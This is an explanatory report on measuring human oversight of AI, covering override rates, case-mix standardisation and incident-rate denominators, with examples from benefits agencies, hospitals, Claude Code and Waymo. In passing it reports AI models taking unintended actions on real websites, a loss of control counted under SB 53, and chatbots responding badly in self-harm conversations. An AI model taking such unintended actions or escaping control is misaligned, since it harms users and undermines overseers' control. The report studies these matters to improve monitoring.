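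An organisation can look for staff who change inputs to avoid recording an override by logging input changes as well as the output. If a caseworker at a benefits agency sees a refusal, edits the applicant's rent, recalculates and then accepts an approval, the system will record an acceptance. The agency should report such cases separately. Some will be corrections of genuine typing mistakes, so the log alone is not proof that staff are avoiding the override button.

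Targets can have the same effect as warnings. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. The EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without proper review. A weekly quota of completed files at the benefits agency would discourage overrides if they take longer than acceptances.

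The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as evidence that staff put their employer's interests first. In the experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. Participants' pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

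The researchers randomly assigned participants to decide alone, with a "generic" AI or with a "fair" AI. The generic AI used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans, while the fair AI used neither. Participants knew which kind they had but were equally likely to follow either one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

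Outcomes differed despite the similar rates. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias. An employer that monitored only how often staff went against the AI could not have told the discriminatory system from the fair one.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) bases its finding about employers' interests on interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not on the choices of all 1,411 participants. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. It is therefore plausible that a manager's wishes affect override rates, but the experiment did not measure by how much. The volunteers also wanted more guidance on when to override,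 which the paper recommends providing. New guidance could change the override rate, so an organisation should record when it takes effect.

To check for pressure, the benefits agency could ask caseworkers to state confidentially, for a random sample of files, whether they disagreed with the recommendation they accepted. If they overrode 2% of the sample and disagreed with another 4%, something other than their judgement is stopping them from overriding. Few reported disagreements would be less informative, because staff who fear their manager may not trust a promise of confidentiality.

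### A higher total from two lower rates

A change in case mix can raise an override rate even when staff override every type of case less often. Suppose the benefits agency classifies applications as simple or complex, and receives many more of the complex type in the second month.

| | Month 1: cases | Month 1: overrides | Month 1: rate | Month 2: cases | Month 2: overrides | Month 2: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
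| Simple | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Complex | 1,000 | 320 | 32% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **500** | **5%** | **10,000** | **1,050** | **10.5%** |

The override rate halves for simple cases and falls by more than a third for complex ones, but the overall rate doubles. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the overall rate is a weighted average, and complex cases, which have a much higher override rate, have grown from a tenth of the total to half.

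Direct standardisation removes this effect by applying each month's rates to the same mix of cases:

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the override rate for one type of case in the month, and each w is that type's share of a fixed standard mix. With month 1 as the standard, the weights are 0.9 for simple cases and 0.1 for complex ones. The standardised rate for month 2 is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. The agency's override rate would have fallen from 5% to 2.9% if the mix had stayed the same.

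Month 2's mix would serve equally well as the standard. Month 1's standardised rate would then be 17%, compared with 10.5% in month 2. The rate falls under either standard, but the size of the drop in percentage points depends on the mix used. An organisation should therefore choose one standard, publish it, and report the actual rate alongside the standardised one. Staff made 1,050 overrides in month 2, and the agency needs that number to plan their work.

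The choice of case mix matters more when the rates move in opposite directions. If the rate for simple cases had risen from 2% to 4% while the rate for complex cases fell from 32% to 20%, the standardised rate would have risen from 5% to 5.6% using month 1's mix, but fallen from 17% to 12% using an equal mix. No single figure can describe such a month fairly, so the agency should report the two rates and explain them separately.

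Case mix also affects workload. Suppose a proper review takes 2.5 minutes for a simple application and 13.5 minutes for a complex one. Month 1's cases then need exactly the 36,000 minutes that the five caseworkers have, while Month 2's need 80,000. The number of cases and the average of 3.6 minutes available for each are unchanged, but in Month 2 staff have less than half the time they need. The falls from 2% to 1% and from 32% to 20% could therefore mean that the software has improved or that staff are rushing, and standardisation cannot show which.

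Override rates can differ widely between types of decision, so a change in case mix can move the combined rate. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take individual actions, according to Anthropic. If plans made up 1% of these decisions, the combined rejection rate would be about 3.4%. If they made up 10%, it would be 6.6%, even though users rejected each type at the same rate as before. Anthropic interprets the difference between the two types as a sign that users scrutinise plans more, although a plan may also contain more to disagree with.

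### New software, rules and staff

Other changes can move the rate overnight, and each calls for its own check.

| Change | How it can move the override rate | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The software makes fewer, more or different errors | Run both versions on the same past cases |
| Review threshold | Easier or harder cases join the queue | Recalculate the rate for cases that both thresholds would send to review |
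| Interface | Overriding takes more or less effort, or the screen shows different evidence | Give the new screen to some staff first |
| Policy | The software keeps applying an old rule | Sort overrides by reason and by the rule that applies |
| Staff | Some people object more readily than others | Recalculate the rate for people who worked in both periods |
| Definition | Some events start or stop counting as overrides | Calculate the rate both ways for at least one month |

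A change in the review threshold can be especially misleading. Suppose staff review the 2,000 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores and override 100 of them, or 5%. The agency then raises the threshold, which adds 2,000 cases with higher scores, and staff override 20 of those. The override rate drops to 3%, even though staff make 20% more overrides and still override 5% of the original kind of case.

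Staff can also differ widely in how often they accept warnings. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and doctors 0.2%. After adjustment for other factors, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely to accept one. A clinic that hired more nurse practitioners could therefore see acceptance rise without anyone changing their habits. The override rate would barely move, because it was 99.1% for nurse practitioners and 99.8% for doctors.

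Changing a default setting can change which decisions reach a person. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. In this mode an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether most actions may go ahead. Users who stay with manual approval still see every request, while those in auto mode see requests mainly after the check has blocked several actions. A rejection rate from September would therefore cover different people and different requests from the 3% reported in August, and a rise to 10% would not show that users had become more careful.

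### Growing familiarity

The override rate may also drift as people get used to a system. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors for 18 months at the Seoul hospital discussed earlier, starting in July 2016, when the hospital had just introduced new prescribing software. The study covered 2.7 million alerts and is the source of the hospital's 61.9% override rate. It included only doctors who had prescribed medication in every month, so staff turnover cannot explain the trend.

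The override rate began to climb more steeply around month 12, according to a piecewise regression, which fits straight lines to successive parts of a time series and estimates where the slope changes. On average, a doctor's rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among trainees than professors, and among doctors who received more alerts.

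Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have made doctors familiar with the system and tired of its alerts, but their data cannot confirm this. The number of alerts increased at about the same time, the supplier updated its database every month, and the researchers acknowledge that a change in the alert rules could have affected the result. The study also compares a full year with July to December, so seasonal differences in illness and prescribing may have contributed. The researchers did not assess whether the additional overrides were appropriate.

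The New York study found little sign of such a decline. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder to vaccinate older patients against flu. The researchers think many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, so the fall was probably due to a change in the patients rather than clinicians losing interest. But they also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. An organisation therefore cannot assume that familiarity will raise or lower its override rate by any particular amount.

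Experience can also change how people intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

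The experienced users seem to check less in advance and interrupt more while the agent is working. A company therefore needs to count both rejected permission requests and interruptions, along with the share of sessions that ran without manual approval. It might conclude from rejections alone that its programmers had stopped supervising the agent, or from interruptions alone that they had become more watchful.

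Part of the change may come from the product's settings. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that users may have changed this setting as they got to know the agent. People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start, or may give it harder tasks. Anthropic could separate these explanations by following the same users over time and comparing similar tasks.

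The benefits agency might see a similar shift. A new caseworker corrects each misread rent figure by hand, while an experienced one reports the faulty scanner to the software team. The experienced caseworker's override rate falls once the team fixes it. The agency should therefore count fault reports and suspensions alongside overrides.

### Finding out which change was responsible

Several of these causes often act at the same time. The agency might install a new model in the same month that it raises quotas and receives more complex applications. No single method can separate all the effects, but combining a few can rule out many explanations.

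Reporting a separate override rate for each type of case, with a standardised total, is the easiest way to adjust for changes in case mix. It works only as far as the categories capture those changes. If complex applications used to come mostly from self-employed people and now come mostly from people with disabilities, the "complex" category no longer covers the same kinds of case. Small categories also have wide confidence intervals. With 10 overrides in 50 complex cases, the rate is 20% and the interval runs from 11% to 33%.

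Redrawing the categories can create a false trend. Suppose that in month 2, when the override rates were 1% for simple cases and 20% for complex ones, a new rule had reclassified 1,000 of the easier complex cases as simple, and that staff had overridden 100 of these. The simple category would then have 150 overrides in 6,000 cases, or 2.5%, and the complex category 900 in 4,000, or 22.5%. Both rates would be higher, although no caseworker had changed a decision and the overall rate was still 10.5%. The agency should define its categories by facts that the AI and the reviewers cannot alter, such as whether the applicant is self-employed, and recalculate past months whenever it changes a definition.

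Marking every known change on a graph of the override rate shows whether the rate moved before or after the change. With enough months of data, the agency can estimate the effect using an interrupted time series:

Oₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·Dₜ·(t − T)

Here Oₜ is the override rate in month t, and the change happens in month T. Dₜ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the existing monthly trend, c is the jump at the change, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. Suppose the rate had been falling by 0.1 percentage points a month before a new model arrived, then dropped by another 1.5 points and continued to fall at the old pace. Then b is −0.1, c is −1.5 and d is 0. A simple before-and-after average would wrongly attribute part of the earlier decline to the model.

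This method needs a reliable list of dates, which the metric record can supply. Cha and colleagues instead estimate from the data when the slope changed. That can reveal a shift nobody had noticed, but it does not identify the cause. Even with a known date, the agency cannot separate the effect of a new model from that of a quota introduced on the same day. If an effect takes months to appear, the agency can easily attribute it to a more recent change.

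To find out whether working conditions are responsible, the agency can fully review a random sample of 1,000 recommendations each month, drawn from all its recommendations, including any that would normally bypass review. Caseworkers get the same instructions and the same 3.6 minutes for each of these files, however busy the month. If the override rate drops to 2% in ordinary work but stays at 5% in the sample, haste is a likely cause. The agency should compare the same kinds of case, because the sample may include some that ordinary review leaves out. If both rates fall together, the software or the cases have probably changed.

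The sample needs to be fairly large. With 50 overrides in 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for the override rate is 3.8% to 6.5%. With 10 in 200, it is 2.7% to 9%, which is too wide to reveal most changes. Reviewing 1,000 files takes 60 hours, a tenth of the team's time. If the agency handles 40,000 cases a month, the time available for each of the other cases falls from 54 seconds to about 50. The sample also will not reveal a pressure that affects all files equally. For example, caseworkers who are afraid of their manager will override too little both in the sample and outside it. Caseworkers may also take more care with a file if they realise it belongs to the sample.

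Staggering changes gives the strongest evidence about the effect of each one. The agency can introduce a new model and a new quota in different months, and use the new model for only a random half of applications at first. Suppose the override rate was 5% last month, and this month it is 3% for the 5,000 applications handled by the new model and 4.5% for the 5,000 handled by the old one. The new model lowered the rate by about 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.2. Comparing 3% with last month's 5% would overstate the effect as 2 points, because the rate also fell under the old model.

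The agency cannot test a new quota or a warning from managers by splitting files in this way, because these changes affect all of a caseworker's work. It could introduce them one office at a time, but with few offices, an unrelated local event could produce the same difference in override rates. Even a perfect random split shows only that the new model lowered the override rate. The model might make fewer mistakes or present its mistakes more convincingly, so a panel should also check a sample of the accepted recommendations from both halves.

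## Turning incident counts into comparable rates

An incident count needs as much context as an override rate, and it also leaves out an unknown number of incidents. The best-known public figures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

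Such a count can rise because people use AI more, because each use becomes more dangerous, or because a larger share of incidents reaches the database:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × reporting propensity

The table gives four explanations that all fit the same rise. The figures for exposure and reporting propensity are invented.

| Explanation | Exposure | Reporting propensity | Actual incidents | Incidents per use |
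|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more dangerous | Unchanged | 20% in both years | 1,165, then 1,810 | Up 55% |
| People used AI more | Tripled | 20% in both years | 1,165, then 1,810 | Down 48% |
| Reporting improved | Unchanged | 20%, then 31% | About 1,165 in both years | Unchanged |
| People used AI more and reporting got worse | Tripled | 20%, then 10% | 1,165, then 3,620 | Up 4% |

The recorded count divided by exposure falls by 48% in both cases where use tripled. In the last one, the apparent improvement comes entirely from worse reporting. An organisation therefore needs some idea of how likely incidents are to be reported, as well as its exposure, before it can say its AI has become safer.

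AI use has grown quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of incidents involving frontier AI (the most advanced models) with an index of its use. The incident index combined measures including database entries, lawsuits and accounts that companies banned, and the usage index combined users, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew almost fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by just over 80%. It still fell by at least 69% when they left out any one data series.

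The size of that fall is much less certain than its direction. A company that underwrites AI risks led the project, and the project's incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented. Only one comparison uses figures from the same company for both incidents and use. OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, a fall of only about 12% per message. Trout and colleagues point out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so even this ratio may not follow the true rate of harm.

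### From an event to a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that must be met before an event appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the event and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

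Small changes at each step compound. If 80% of events pass each of the six steps, about 26% reach the database. If the share rises to 85% at every step, about 38% reach it, and the count goes up by 44% with no additional harm.

Some harms are much more likely than others to be recorded in incident databases. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can be in the news within hours. A credit model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, and the applicants it rejects may not know that software was involved. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and high-profile events.

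Incident counts also depend on the database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news reports in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Some of the difference comes from duplication, because the OECD's software can count one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. Including the hazards would raise the total by 58%. Both databases also add old incidents as they learn of them, so anyone who quotes a total should give the database, the definition and the date.

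Companies disclose few incidents to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so these omissions aren't necessarily violations. But because disclosure varies so much by type of harm, an analyst who estimated a single reporting propensity from system failures and applied it to disinformation would greatly underestimate the unreported harm.

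### From two trends to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for situations where nobody has complete data. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in two periods, using official records where they exist and combining partial sources where they don't. If no usable figures exist, experts can suggest a range. If they can't agree, or the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, the analyst gives no estimate.

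Finally, the analyst compares the two trends. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure has risen. The analyst classifies the result as one of four trajectories, or as "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
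| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The monitoring question is how many times a year the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

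No source counts such conversations across all chatbots, so the researchers started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to their estimate of how many Americans used any chatbot each week, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate how many of the conversations went wrong, they used OpenAI's tests of its models in difficult conversations about self-harm, which they read as showing undesired responses about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

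| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", although the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, the 95% range for the change in the harmful share runs from a fall of about 82% to a rise of about 73%. They calculated weights of 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

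The case is weaker than it looks from the three rows of numbers. The harm figure and the exposure figure both use the same estimate of conversations, so that estimate has little effect on the share. Nearly all the improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The calculation assumes other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, and that ordinary conversations go wrong as often as the deliberately difficult ones in the tests. Neither assumption is safe for the companion apps popular with teenagers, which Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying separately.

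Counting database entries would have been worse, because one entry can cover many harms. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the 2025 entries described widespread problems rather than individual cases.

### Checking a database against compulsory reports

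Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If a database always misses 80% of incidents, its count still rises and falls with the true number. But media attention, a major source of bias, changes all the time.

A second paper gives reason to doubt that the biases cancel. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the way health agencies track epidemics with incomplete data. They propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

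1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion without effective safeguards
4. Persistently common, without effective safeguards
5. Persistent, but with safeguards that reduce it
6. Rare because safeguards work

Their method adjusts incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where the data allow, then uses statistical models to estimate the phase. They tested it on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

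The researchers classified 85 months twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from California's collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for late reports. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported collisions to California throughout.

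Some disagreement was inevitable because California's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The mileage data also cover only part of the period, so much of the comparison uses raw counts rather than risk per mile. Even so, a company or regulator that relied on the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions became more or less common.

Abraham and colleagues think experts can learn more by reading the individual reports. When they did so, they identified three turning points in California: the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because the researchers already knew the industry's history. The turning points also concern how much the companies drove, not how dangerous each mile was.

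They then applied the method to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. No authority collects compulsory reports of deepfakes, so the researchers used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for exposure. The adjusted figures rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw count did, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study. The result held up when they changed their statistical settings, but the popularity of software is a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make or how many people see them.

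### Choosing the unit of exposure

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls this lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Santoro is a management professor who advised an incident-classification project run by organisations involved in both frameworks. The paper argues that a rising count could reflect more failures, wider use, better detection or better reporting. Each explanation would call for a different policy, so a regulator cannot choose one from the count alone.

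Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how often a system is used, not just how many organisations use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the US by revenue) use software to track job applicants. But employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influences, so nobody can calculate the rate of discrimination per decision.

Healthcare has the opposite problem, because it has several plausible denominators. Santoro describes three: outputs from an AI system, clinical decisions that a system informed, and patient encounters in which a system was active. The example below applies each one to an imaginary hospital with 20 harmful events in a year.

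| Unit of exposure | Number in the year | Harmful events per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| AI-assisted clinical decisions | 50,000 | 40 |
| Patient encounters with AI active | 10,000 | 200 |

If the hospital installed background software that produced another two million outputs nobody read, its incident rate per output would halve, but no patient would be safer. The number of decisions is harder to inflate this way, and decisions are where the AI can affect care. Santoro notes that most hospitals' record systems don't yet mark which decisions AI informed, although better logging could fix this. The benefits agency already has such a log, so it can report incidents per 10,000 decisions.

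Even with a well-chosen denominator, a hospital cannot tell from the rate of harm per AI-assisted decision whether the AI caused the harm, because some patients would have been harmed anyway. It would need to compare these patients with similar ones treated without AI. An average can also hide higher rates for particular groups, so Santoro wants hospitals to break the figures down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. A change in the mix of patients can distort the combined rate too, just as case mix distorts an override rate.

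### Crashes per mile

US federal crash data for self-driving cars don't include miles driven, a natural unit for calculating rates, although Santoro considers these cars the one field in which the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. NHTSA therefore doesn't adjust its crash figures for exposure, and it warns that one crash can produce several reports. In an earlier summary, it wrote that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

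The missing mileage data can be obtained. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage data from several manufacturers to study driver-assistance features. The manufacturers collected the data in different ways, but the results were consistent with earlier studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

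Without such reports, analysts have to estimate the miles. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. For 2025, they scaled up Waymo's mileage based on its share of the industry, using the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles and the higher one about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

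The definition of a reportable crash also changed during the comparison period. From 16 June 2025, NHTSA applied a minimum level of property damage to less severe crashes of self-driving cars, so some crashes that would have counted in 2024 no longer did. The 2025 total would have needed about 740 more crashes to keep the rate at 9.4. That is a large number for half a year, but minor contacts are common. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The true rate probably fell, but by less than the published rate did. The release notes for Waymo's own safety data (Waymo, 2025) handle the change well, giving the date of the new rule and listing the separate federal files from before and after it.

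Whether 5.4 crashes per million miles is good depends on how often human drivers crash on similar roads. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

| Location | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
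| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| All five locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Waymo also excludes motorways from the benchmark and weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

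Crashes are also counted differently for the two groups. Self-driving companies must report many minor collisions, while the human figures come from police records, and NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to allow for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the overall reduction 74%. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the size of the gap doesn't depend heavily on this adjustment, and the company publishes the data others need to check it.

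### Why an organisation's own count moves

An organisation knows its own exposure better than outsiders do, but its incident count can still change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the benefits agency records 12 incidents one month and 24 the next, and makes 10,000 decisions in each.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that staff or applicants reported | 12 | 9 |
| Incidents that a new check against tax records found first | – | 10 |
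| Near misses, which the agency had not counted before | – | 5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **24** |

The count doubled because the agency introduced a new tool and a wider definition. Reports from staff and applicants fell from 12 to 9, though that doesn't prove improvement. If four of the ten incidents that the tax check found would otherwise have led to complaints, the comparable figure for the second month is 13. With numbers this small, chance could also explain the difference. The agency should publish near misses separately, and show incidents from the old sources and the new tool on separate lines until it has several months of both.

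Two overlapping sources can also help estimate how many incidents the agency misses, a method epidemiologists call capture–recapture. Suppose complaints reveal 30 wrongful refusals in a year and the tax check reveals 40, with 12 on both lists. Complaints therefore caught 12 of the 40 cases the tax check found, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all wrongful refusals, there were about 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100, of which the two lists together contain only 58. The estimate is reliable only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Large errors are probably easier to find by either route, in which case the true total is above 100.

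Incident counts can depend on how companies detect incidents. NHTSA explains that a vehicle manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. A regulator that ranked the two by their counts would penalise the manufacturer with better information.

Late discovery makes the most recent period look safer than it was. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal crash from social media two weeks afterwards, and of another after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, one of which it had found about two months after it happened. In the AI Incident Database, the average delay for self-driving cars was 170 days.

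An organisation can correct for delays in discovery if it logs when each incident happened as well as when someone discovered it. If past records show that 60% of a quarter's incidents are discovered within three months of the quarter's end, a count of 18 for a quarter that ended three months ago suggests a final total of about 30. The estimate will be wrong if discovery has become faster or slower, so the organisation should label recent figures as provisional and update them.

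### More reports and less harm

A rising incident count may mean that people have become more willing to report problems. A panel that re-decided all of the benefits agency's cases found that 300 applicants had received a wrong decision in one month. If the incident log contained 12 of those errors, the reporting propensity was 4%. A campaign that persuaded staff to report 8% of errors would double the count even if the number of wrong decisions stayed the same, and would give the agency twice as many cases to learn from.

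Collecting more reports can help to reduce harm. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project in American medicine, which used pooled data from malpractice claims to develop best practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The benefit depends on what people do with the information, so neither example shows that a higher count is good in itself. But a manager who rewards teams for low incident counts is likely to receive fewer reports, and harm may increase as a result.

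To distinguish better reporting from greater danger, the agency can track an outcome that is hard to overlook or hide. If reports of minor errors double while evictions linked to wrongful refusals stay the same, better reporting is the likelier explanation, provided the agency learns of evictions from court records and not from its own staff. Waymo focuses on injuries and airbag deployments for a similar reason, since they are harder to miss than scratches. But the most serious outcomes are usually rare, so a change in them may take years to detect.

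Severity ratings can help separate trivial events from serious ones, but people often disagree about them. In a small pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near matches, was 0.31, which counts as only "fair" on the usual scale. Some incident reports were incomplete, which may have made the task harder.

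The benefits agency could reduce such disagreement by recording what happened instead of rating each incident from one to five. It might keep separate counts of incidents that delayed a payment by less than a week, delayed one by more than a month, or led to the loss of a home. It shouldn't combine these counts into a single weighted score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a reader couldn't tell whether a score of 100 meant one eviction or 100 late payments.

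### Three laws and three different counts

Some incident counts come from reports required by law, and each law covers different events. The table compares three of these laws, drawing on the summary by Mengesha and colleagues.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or healthcare | Frontier models from a handful of developers | Frontier models from a handful of developers |
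| What developers must report | Serious incidents | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| Start date | August 2026 on the original timetable | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Must the reports be public? | No | No | No |

In April 2026, Santoro gave August as the start of incident reporting in Europe, but the European Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. Providers should check which date now applies to their products.

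The American laws also differ. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article from the news service The Paypers, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A developer with three days may report an event that a longer investigation would have shown to be harmless, so New York could receive more reports than California about the same models.

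Suppose the same events happen in both Europe and California in one year. Diagnostic software that counts as high-risk contributes to the deaths of two patients in separate hospitals. A frontier developer loses control of a model in a way that California's law covers. A chatbot gives 5,000 people wrong advice about their benefits, and each loses a small amount of money. Probably, Article 73 would produce two reports, SB 53 would produce one, and neither law would produce a report about the chatbot. Dividing each count by population or hours of use wouldn't make the counts comparable, because the two laws cover different events.

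Reports under these laws are also a poor measure of AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. An organisation that reported nothing under any of the three laws may still have harmed many people. Its own records should therefore use a wider definition than the law requires.

### Falling rates and growing harm

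A company can use a falling rate to draw attention away from growing harm. In the chatbot example, the share of harmful conversations fell by 44% while their estimated number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Hospitals and crisis lines have to deal with the larger number, and the people affected are not helped by the many other conversations that went well. Mengesha and colleagues accept this point and advise readers to look at the underlying estimates as well as the trajectory, because even a "receding" harm may be a heavy burden.

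Reporting only the total would also be misleading, because AI sometimes replaces something more dangerous. At the published rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. If every Waymo trip replaced a similar trip with a human driver, more driving by Waymo would mean more Waymo crashes but fewer crashes overall. If some passengers would otherwise have taken the train, the reduction would be smaller. An organisation should report both the total and the rate and, if it has good evidence, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI.

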